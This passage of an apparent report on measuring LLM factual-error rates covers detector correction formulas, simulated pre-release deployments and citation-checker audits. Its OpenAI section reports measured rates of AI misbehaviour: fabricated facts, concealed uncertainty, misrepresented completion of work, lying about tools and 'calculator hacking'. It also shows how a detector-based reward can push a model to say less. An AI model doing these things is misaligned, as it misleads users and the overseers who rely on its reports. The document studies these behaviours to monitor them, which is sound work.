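Recording why a claim is undecidable also helps. Some of the undecidable claims in the VeriScore study were too vague to check, such as one about "a systematic review" that didn't identify the review. For others, the search found nothing about part of the claim, and for 7 of the 320 claims the sources conflicted. A better search might settle the last two kinds, but a vague claim needs its context or clearer wording.

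### Agreement between annotators

Clear rules and practice evidently help annotators agree, so the kappa of only 0.59 among AuthenHallu's annotators doesn't necessarily mean that judging real conversations in context is too subjective. Agreement was similar for VERIFY, at 0.57, but higher for VeriScore's verdicts, at 0.73. Metropolitansky and Larson used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, to measure agreement on whether sentences contained a factual claim. It rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one, after annotators had discussed their disagreements.

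Kappa also tends to be lower when one label is much more common than the other. It is calculated as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. VERIFY's annotators agreed on 85.9% of units, and a kappa of 0.57 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, because most units were factual. With equal numbers of factual and other units, the same 85.9% would have given a kappa of about 0.72. Low kappas are therefore to be expected in deployment data, where errors are rare, and studies should publish the raw agreement as well.

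Asking annotators separate questions might also reduce disagreement. AuthenHallu's annotators gave each exchange one verdict that covered factual errors, contradictions and failures to follow the request. Two annotators who give different verdicts may agree on what the reply claims and what the evidence shows, and disagree only on whether the user wanted something else.

### What a dataset must record

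Nobody can apply this procedure to a dataset that contains only isolated claims and true-or-false labels. For each item, the dataset needs:

- the whole conversation, including any instructions from the developer and any documents the model received
- the date of the conversation, and the user's location where laws or customs matter
- each claim in its original words, its rewritten form, and its position in the response
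- the standard and date that the annotators used
- the evidence they found, saved as it was on the day they found it
- every annotator's verdict, with the reason for any "undecidable"
- the severity of each error and the user's apparent purpose

Existing datasets have some of these features. VeriFact's benchmark, FactRBench, stores complete web pages, so later researchers can use the same evidence even after the originals change. AuthenHallu keeps both exchanges of each conversation, but it labels only whether each exchange contains an error and, if so, what kind, so it can't be used to count false alarms on single claims.

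## Estimating the error rate of a deployed model

Checking every reply in context takes too long, so a company that wants to know how often its chatbot is wrong may run a fast detector on all its traffic and count the flags. The flagged share is a poor estimate by itself, because some flags are false and some errors go unflagged. A simple formula can correct for both, but only if the company knows how often the detector makes each mistake on that traffic.

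### Correcting the flagged share

If a share *p* of responses contain an error, a detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* flags this share of all responses:

*f* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

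Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate flags 24% of responses. The estimated error rate is (24 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 5.7%. At that rate, about 57 of 1,000 responses contain an error. The detector would flag about 51 of those and about 189 of the other 943, for a total of 240, or 24%. Using the flagged share as the error rate would overstate it more than fourfold.

The flagged share can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on how common errors are. The detector in this example flags too many responses when fewer than two-thirds contain an error, and too few when more do. In the paper's simulations, confidence intervals from a judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while intervals for the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

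When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. In the next table, the flagged share stays at 24% and the recall stays at 90%.

| False positive rate used | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 16% | 10.8% |
| 18% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 22% | 2.9% |
| 24% | 0% |
| 26% | −3.1% |

Recall matters much less here. Using 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only from 5.7% to 6.7%.

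An error rate cannot be negative, so a negative estimate shows that the false positive rate used was too high or that a sample was too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports such estimates for a judge that checked whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's two accuracy rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

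Recall is critical when a detector misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions had a recall of about 20%. If such a judge never raises a false alarm and flags 10% of replies, about half of the replies contain a defect. The judge flagged nothing on one of the test sets, which is very weak evidence about how many defects there were.

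As the paper acknowledges, the 50% is only a rough illustration, because the judge's recall was measured over kinds of defect, while its flags were counted over replies.

### Rates taken from other text

The peer reviews in *HalluPeer* show what happens when the detector's rates come from the wrong text. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged 23.4% of the real reviews. With its recall of 85% and false positive rate of about 13% on synthetic reviews, the correction gives

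(23.4 − 13) / (85 − 13) ≈ 14%

but the experts found errors in only 1.7% of the real reviews. The corrected estimate is about eight times too high.

Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the false positive rate, which was 22.1% on the real reviews. Using that rate in the formula and leaving recall at 85% lowers the estimate to 2.1%. Also using the recall from the real reviews, 100%, gives exactly 1.7%. This result is not evidence for the method, because the recall and false positive rate came from the same labels as the 1.7%.

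A user could not have spotted the problem from the detector's output. An estimate of 14% looks plausible, and a flag rate of 23.4% could result from many real errors or many false alarms. Only labels on real reviews can distinguish the two, so we have to measure the detector's rates on a labelled sample of the text whose error rate we want to know.

### What to do with 1,000 labels

A company with a labeled random sample of its own traffic can estimate the model's error rate by counting the errors in the sample. Whether a factuality detector improves that estimate depends on how good the detector is and how common errors are.

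Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge gives a more precise estimate than counting, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited traffic and that people label the same number of items either way. For a judge that is right about a share *q* of both wrong and correct items, correction is better only if

*p*(1 − *p*) > *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)²

A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if between 17% and 83% of items are wrong. At 95% accuracy the minimum falls to about 6%, and at 99% to about 1%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough to beat counting, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

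Detectors are more useful for choosing which items people should label. Suppose the company labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged responses, each chosen at random from its group. With the detector from the first example, it should find about 107 errors among the flagged responses and 4 among the unflagged ones. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

24% × 107/500 + 76% × 4/500 ≈ 5.7%

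Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 11% (111 errors in 1,000 labelled responses), nearly double the true rate.

A fourth method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the errors counted in a random sample and adjusts for chance differences between the sample and all traffic. If the detector flags 26% of the sample but only 24% of all traffic, the sample probably contains slightly too many errors, so the method lowers the estimate. A version called PPI++ chooses the size of the adjustment to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this weak detector, it would lower the estimate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

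The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the four methods when the true error rate is 5.7%, people label 1,000 responses, and the detector has checked so much traffic that the flagged share is known exactly.

| Use of the 1,000 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Measure the detector's rates, then correct the flagged share | 2.2% to 9.2% |
| Count the errors in a random sample | 4.3% to 7.2% |
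| Count the errors, then adjust with PPI++ | 4.4% to 7.0% |
| Label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged responses, then weight | 4.7% to 6.8% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes last even though it uses the right rates. It is most useful when someone can't get labels on the new text and has good reason to think the detector behaves the same way there as it did elsewhere.

Labelling only the flagged responses would save work but leave missed errors out of the estimate. Missed errors are about a tenth of all errors in this example, but they would be four-fifths with the judge from *Catching One in Five*. Annotators also shouldn't see the detector's verdict before they decide. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed it, which, according to the paper, biases the labels towards the judge's verdict.

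The same paper shows that a good estimate of the total doesn't make individual flags reliable. Its judge gave 24 wrong verdicts, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but these mostly cancelled out and shifted the estimated rate by only four percentage points.

### Intervals for rare and clustered errors

The 1.7% for the real peer reviews is based on 20 errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.6%. When a sample contains no errors, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which understates the uncertainty. A better 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate a sample of *n* items would contain at least one error 95% of the time. If a sample of 500 unflagged responses contains no errors, up to about 0.6% of all unflagged responses could still be wrong.

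A detector's measured recall is also uncertain. Qwen3-32B caught all 20 errors in the real reviews, but treating its recall as exactly 100% would make a corrected estimate look too certain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by drawing 200,000 sets of plausible values for the flagged share and the judge's two accuracy rates, then applying the correction to each set. With only 48 labelled items in each arm of its experiment, plausible values for the corrected difference between two arms ranged from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

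Errors that cluster also widen the interval. If a model misunderstands one user's question and repeats the mistake in ten replies, those ten errors tell us little more than one would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. To get an interval, the researchers repeated these steps 10,000 times:

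1. Draw 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the pairs from each paper together.
2. Draw new values for the judge's two accuracy rates, to reflect the small number of labels.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction and record the result.

The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a chatbot, the first step would be to draw whole conversations, or all of one user's conversations, instead of papers. The method still assumes that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs it judged, and redrawing cannot test that assumption.

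### Reusing a judge's rates for another model

Researchers disagree about how safe it is to measure a judge's rates on one labelled set of responses and reuse them on others. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when only the share of errors changes. In their simulation, half the test items were correct, while the share in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased when the two shares differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction did not. The simulation kept the judge's two rates the same in both sets, whereas the rates differed between *HalluPeer*'s synthetic and real reviews.

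Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on real judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known correct answers, and two LLM judges graded their responses. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

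| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, rates shared by both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The judges' raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with the same pair of rates for both models made the mistake two or three times as large. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so no single pair of rates could fit both.

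The errors are this large because the correction divides by *R* − *F*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point in the numerator into an error of about eleven points in the estimate. PPI++ doesn't divide by *J*, and it relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is poor. It picked the better model here but greatly overstated the difference.

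Biology was an extreme case. On mathematics questions the two models were almost equally accurate, and PPI++'s estimates of the difference were within about a point of the truth. The correction with shared rates was still wrong by 6 to 9 points, even though the judges' rates for the two models didn't clearly differ.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for every model, and the difference in *J* between models, before relying on a corrected comparison. A company that replaces its chatbot with a newer model would therefore need to label some of the new model's responses. Otherwise, a change in how well the judge recognises errors can be mistaken for a change in how often the chatbot makes them.

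### OpenAI's simulated deployments

All these methods require a model that people already use. OpenAI has developed a way to estimate error rates before release, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

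1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
5. Use an LLM judge with fixed instructions to measure how often each known kind occurs.
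6. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, business and API traffic, and any conversation with an attached file. The results may therefore not hold for work with documents, where faithfulness errors are a particular concern.

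Each judge checked for one of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tools. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast rates and the rates later observed had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests used prompts chosen because they had caused failures. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation predicted the direction of 92% of such changes correctly, compared with 54% for the older tests.

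For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five categories that involve some kind of dishonesty.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
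|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresented completion of work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as predicted. The rate of fabricated facts was predicted to halve, but it rose by a fifth. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, was 21 times as common as predicted.

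OpenAI finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release because the team had improved its software in the meantime. No one on the team had yet looked at the model's actual rates. OpenAI also corrected a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the simple forecast look worse than it was.

To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Users' requests were therefore the same, so any difference from the model's real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the error in the categories with the largest errors. Without that error, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation used different software from ChatGPT, and reports having since fixed this.

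Replies that depend on tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, and at first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

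### What the rate of fabricated facts measures

OpenAI defines "fabricated facts" much more narrowly than factual errors. A reply counts only if it presents something as true that the model's own reasoning indicates is not. A wrong date is a factual error, but it is a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicated that the date was wrong. In principle, a fabricated fact could even be true, if the reasoning was mistaken.

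None of the 20 categories covers honest mistakes, so the 322 cases per 100,000 replies (0.32%) are not an estimate of GPT-5.4's factual error rate. Nor do they conflict with the finding that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error. The same method could forecast honest mistakes if the judge checked each claim against outside evidence, but that would cost far more per reply.

Even for the narrow category, agreement between the forecast and later rates wouldn't prove that either was right. Both were measured with the same judge, so any false positives would inflate both. A false positive rate of 0.1% would add about 100 cases per 100,000 replies, nearly a third of the measured rate. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI had validated the judges but that the judges may be imperfect, and the published rates are uncorrected.

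The team calculated that searching about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would probably find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases, and the team assumed that its search would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the sample at all. For failures this rare, the paper suggests sampling conversations where they are more likely and then correcting for the selection, as in the weighted sample of flagged and unflagged responses above.

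### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't run this simulation on ChatGPT's traffic, so OpenAI tested whether public conversations could serve instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, rewrote the last reply in each conversation, and an LLM judge checked the new replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour.

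The resulting rates differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred replies from one that occurs once in ten thousand, but they can't show whether a new model has halved its error rate. In a related comparison by Williams and colleagues, using WildChat to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

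WildChat gave much worse forecasts for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with longer tasks and tools, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This can't be a ratio of multiplicative errors, because they also report an average factor of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are these six. It may refer to absolute differences in rates, which tend to be larger for common behaviours. The forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure that accounts for how rare each behaviour is.

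The conversations in the sample are probably part of the reason. About two-thirds contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who agree to have their conversations published may also avoid asking about their health or debts, where a factual error could do the most harm.

### Who can check the numbers

Fabricated facts are also harder for outsiders to study because their definition depends on the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't normally release. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their test without showing the judge the reasoning. The average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outsiders can study ordinary factual errors more easily in this respect, because they can check a claim against the world without seeing the model's reasoning.

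The test of WildChat also depended on OpenAI's measurements of its private traffic, which other researchers can't confirm, though they can repeat the WildChat half. Sheahan and Carroll would like AI companies to validate more public datasets this way, especially ones with longer conversations and tool use. Earlier OpenAI models wrote the original replies in WildChat, and until other companies run the same test, nobody knows whether it predicts their models' behaviour as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's models.

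Companies that build products on someone else's model can estimate their error rate more easily, because they have records of their own users' conversations. A bank can label a few hundred of its chatbot's replies, if its customers' consent and the law allow it, without needing OpenAI's traffic or WildChat. It should repeat this from time to time, because rates change even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

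Developers could make their figures easier to check without publishing any conversations. They could have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies, then publish the number of right and wrong replies in each group, along with the share of all replies that were flagged. Anyone could then calculate the error rate and its confidence interval. Readers would still have to trust the labels, unless an independent auditor labelled some of the same replies on the company's premises.

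## The costs of false positives and of missed errors

A developer who has measured a detector's recall and false positive rate on real traffic still has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on what happens when the detector flags a claim. A false positive that only adds a line to a log is almost harmless, but one that leads to an accusation of fraud can damage a career.

### When a flag is worth raising

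Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed error, in any common unit. If a claim is wrong with probability *p*, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, because the flag does harm only if the claim is right. Leaving it alone costs *p* × C_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

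The table applies this rule to four uses of a flag, with invented costs. The last column shows the highest false positive rate at which flagging still saves more than it costs overall, assuming the detector has 90% recall and 5% of items contain an error.

| What the flag does | C_FP : C_FN | Flag if *p* is above | Highest worthwhile false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a silent log entry | 1 : 99 | 1% | 100% |
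| Shows the reader a warning | 1 : 4 | 20% | 19% |
| Blocks a medical answer | 1 : 1 | 50% | 4.7% |
| Accuses an author of fabrication | 99 : 1 | 99% | 0.05% |

With these costs, even logging every response is better than logging none. The false positive rate has to be about 400 times lower for an accusation than for a warning.

The harm from blocking an answer is hardest to estimate for medical questions. If a parent asks for a child's dose of paracetamol, a wrong answer could cause an injury, while a blocked one means the parent has to check the leaflet in the box. A missed error might then be 20 times as harmful as a false positive, and the threshold would fall to about 5%. If someone asks how to help a person who is choking, blocking a correct answer could be as harmful as giving a wrong one. A single threshold for all medical answers will therefore be wrong for some of them.

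The rule needs accurate probabilities, which raw detector scores often aren't. It also assumes that a correct flag prevents all the harm from an error. If readers act on only a share *e* of correct warnings, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + *e* × C_FN). For the warning in the table, the threshold rises from 20% to 71% if readers act on one correct warning in ten.

### One million responses a day

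Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day and 5% of them contain an error, which is close to the rate of major errors OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 45,000 errors, misses 5,000 and wrongly flags 95,000 correct responses.

Without the detector, 50,000 wrong responses would reach users every day, but two-thirds of the detector's flags are false. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false flag. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a false warning, the warnings prevent 180,000 units of harm and cause 95,000, so they are worth showing even though most are false. If the detector blocks responses instead, and blocking a correct response does as much harm as missing an error, it prevents 45,000 units and causes 95,000.

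The developer could also raise the threshold. If this reduces recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 1%, the detector misses 15,000 more errors but produces 85,500 fewer false positives. This is an improvement unless a missed error is more than 5.7 times as harmful as a false positive.

There is some evidence of the harm missed errors cause. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into one group's advice, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that such errors can mislead trained people, but it did not measure how often they occur.

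Rare errors also add up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers in four large archives contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

### How readers respond to warnings

General disclaimers seem to have little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others. Both groups gave the advice little weight, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

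The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that made people trust AI less as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

A detector's flag might work better because it points to a particular claim, but it can also make the unflagged text look more accurate than it is. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which tested a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, calls this the "implied truth effect", and one of the study's participants raised the same concern. In the example above, this effect would make the 5,000 missed errors more harmful than they would be without a detector.

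Highlights that mark supporting facts can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. Those who saw the highlights took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 without them, but they also tended to believe the answers were right.

The meaning of a flag may matter too. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), researchers told participants that orange highlighting meant either that Google had found content that differed from the statement or that it had found nothing relevant. A reader who sees orange on an obscure but true statement can't tell which one the highlighting means.

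None of these experiments varied the share of warnings that were false, so they don't show how high that share can get before readers start to ignore warnings. The closest evidence is a 2019 study that *HoT* cites, in which low-quality highlights made people less accurate at classification tasks. Until someone measures this effect for factuality warnings, a developer has to guess *e* in the formula above, and *e* may well fall as false warnings accumulate.

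### Detectors as training rewards

A reader can dismiss a false flag, but a model trained to avoid flags will also learn to avoid correct claims that get flagged. Suppose training gives a model one point for each claim a detector passes and subtracts nine for each claim it flags. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, a correct claim earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average. The model then gains nothing by stating even a fact it is sure of, and loses points by stating anything less certain, so saying less is a good strategy.

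*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports an experiment on 140 answers that two people had labelled as free of hallucinations. When the researchers cut the answers down to their core content, removing about two-thirds of a typical answer, the judge's false positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A model trained on this judge's verdicts could therefore improve its score by leaving out correct detail, though the researchers did not train one.

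A different problem appeared in actual training when *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) first rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points and the model gave more supported facts, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the added facts were irrelevant.

Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in precision. When the researchers also added a large reward for detail, the model made 88% more claims than the original, but its win rate fell back to 45.7%. So whether a factuality reward reduces the number of claims a model makes depends on what else the reward includes.

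*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise adds a reward for answers that people would prefer and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty makes the detector's effect harder to isolate, because a model trained with both might write shorter answers even if the detector produced no false positives.

These results don't show whether such training makes models hedge more. Testing that would require training copies of the same model with detectors that differ only in their false positive rate, then counting how often each copy hedges or refuses on questions it can answer.

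### Disputes over citation checkers

Tools that check references in scientific papers provide the best evidence on disputed flags, because a reference either matches a real publication or doesn't. But an audit of references can still go badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the main finding of its first version, which reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be resolved.

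The earlier program had misread valid identifiers and extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. A new check found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of them was among the 939 that the first audit had flagged, so that audit's precision and recall were both zero.

Other audits have had people check the flags before reporting a result.

| Audit | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
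|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing conferences, 2024–2025 | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Computing education papers | 464 references | 30 | 6.5% |
| Sample of submissions to ICLR 2026 | 90 papers | 50 | 56% |

The first row comes from Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, the second from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), and the third from GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker. Fortune (2026) reports GPTZero's claim that its tool is more than 99% accurate. If that accuracy is per reference, the claim is compatible with 40 wrongly flagged papers out of 300. Papers in the first audit had about 42 references each. At that length, 300 papers would contain 12,600 references, and an error rate of 1% would produce 126 mistakes.

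Which tool is best depends on how common fabricated references are. In Badalova and Mayr's test, where about a third of the references were problematic, RefChecker caught 32 of 33 and HalluCiteChecker caught 18. RefChecker also wrongly flagged 36 genuine references, compared with 20 for HalluCiteChecker. Many editors would accept 16 more false alarms to catch 14 more bad references. But if only 1% of references were problematic and both tools kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, RefChecker would raise about 53 extra false alarms for each additional bad reference it caught.

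Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), who developed RefChecker, report in *Phantom References* that roughly 5% of NeurIPS papers from 2025 contain at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero had found at least one in only 1.1% of those papers. GPTZero may have missed many, or RefChecker may have raised false alarms. The definitions of a hallucinated reference may also differ, since Russinovich and colleagues count real papers cited with substantially wrong authors.

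A flagged citation can now lead to serious penalties at conferences. According to GPTZero, the EMNLP conference may reject a paper for a single unverifiable reference and bar all its authors from submitting for two years, although senior programme committee members check the flags first. In 2026, the ACL conference rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after experts had confirmed every flagged citation. It later required the papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

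Penalties like these require a human check. A tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references would flag about 4% of sound papers with 42 references each, or about 165 of 4,000 such papers at a conference.

ICML set a much stricter standard when it rejected 497 papers because reviewers among their authors had broken its rules on using language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) puts the probability of wrongly flagging even one compliant review at 0.0001. That system looked for AI use rather than factual errors, but a false accusation does similar harm.

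Even when a checker correctly flags a false reference, people disagree about how serious the error is and how to respond. The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a language model to format a citation. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, replies that invented references are invented evidence, and that conferences should treat even a few of them as seriously as invented experimental results. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties, because authors may have copied a false reference from a source such as Google Scholar. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* quotes the publisher PLOS as saying that misconduct requires intent, which a citation checker can't detect.

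I think Jessica is right that authors are responsible for checking their references, but that justifies rejecting a paper more readily than calling its authors dishonest, because the two actions have different consequences and need different evidence.

### Screening in two stages

A cheap, sensitive detector can check everything and send its flags to a stronger judge or a person, so that a first false positive costs only a second look. In the example of a million responses, the first detector sends on 45,000 errors and 95,000 sound responses. Suppose a stronger judge has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first detector's. It confirms 40,500 of the errors and 4,750 of the sound responses, for a combined precision of

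40,500 / (40,500 + 4,750) ≈ 90%

Precision has risen from 32% to 90%, and the expensive judge has processed only 14% of the responses. But recall is lower. The two stages together miss 9,500 errors instead of 5,000, and the second stage cannot recover an error that the first one passed.

The two stages' mistakes are probably correlated. If the first detector wrongly flags a sound response, perhaps because it concerns someone with a common name, the judge may wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the judge wrongly confirms 30% of the first detector's false positives, 28,500 remain and precision falls to 59%. A test on randomly chosen sound responses might not reveal this, because the judge's overall false positive rate would still be about 5% if it wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the sound responses that the first detector had passed. Developers should therefore test the second stage on items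 that the first stage has flagged.

Correlation between the two stages can also help, because errors obvious enough for the first detector to catch may also be easy for the judge. The two stages would then miss fewer than 9,500 errors, but still at least 5,000.

Using several filters in a row can make the false positive rate very low. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit published in *The Lancet* that checked 97.1 million references and reported 4,046 as fabricated, with a precision of 91%. If that precision applies to all 4,046, about 364 of them were genuine, or about one in every 270,000 references checked. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 97,000 false alarms.

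Such strict filtering may have missed many fabricated references. Practical Neurology notes that the audit estimated precision but not recall, and left out references without PubMed identifiers. At the end of 2025, it found fabrications in about 0.013% of references. Badalova and Mayr report that the audit that produced the estimate of 146,932 citations put the 2025 rate for the same archive at 0.27%, about twenty times as high. This second audit matched titles and subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before language models were common, so its method may explain part of the gap.

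When people do the second check, their time limits how many flags they can examine. Sakai and colleagues found that 77% of papers with four or more suspicious citations contained at least one that was fabricated, compared with 5% of papers with only one suspicious citation. Checking only the papers with four or more would mean reading 77 papers instead of 2,950, but it would find only 59 of the 295 papers with fabricated citations. Another 123 were among the papers with a single suspicious citation, where finding each one would take about 18 checks.
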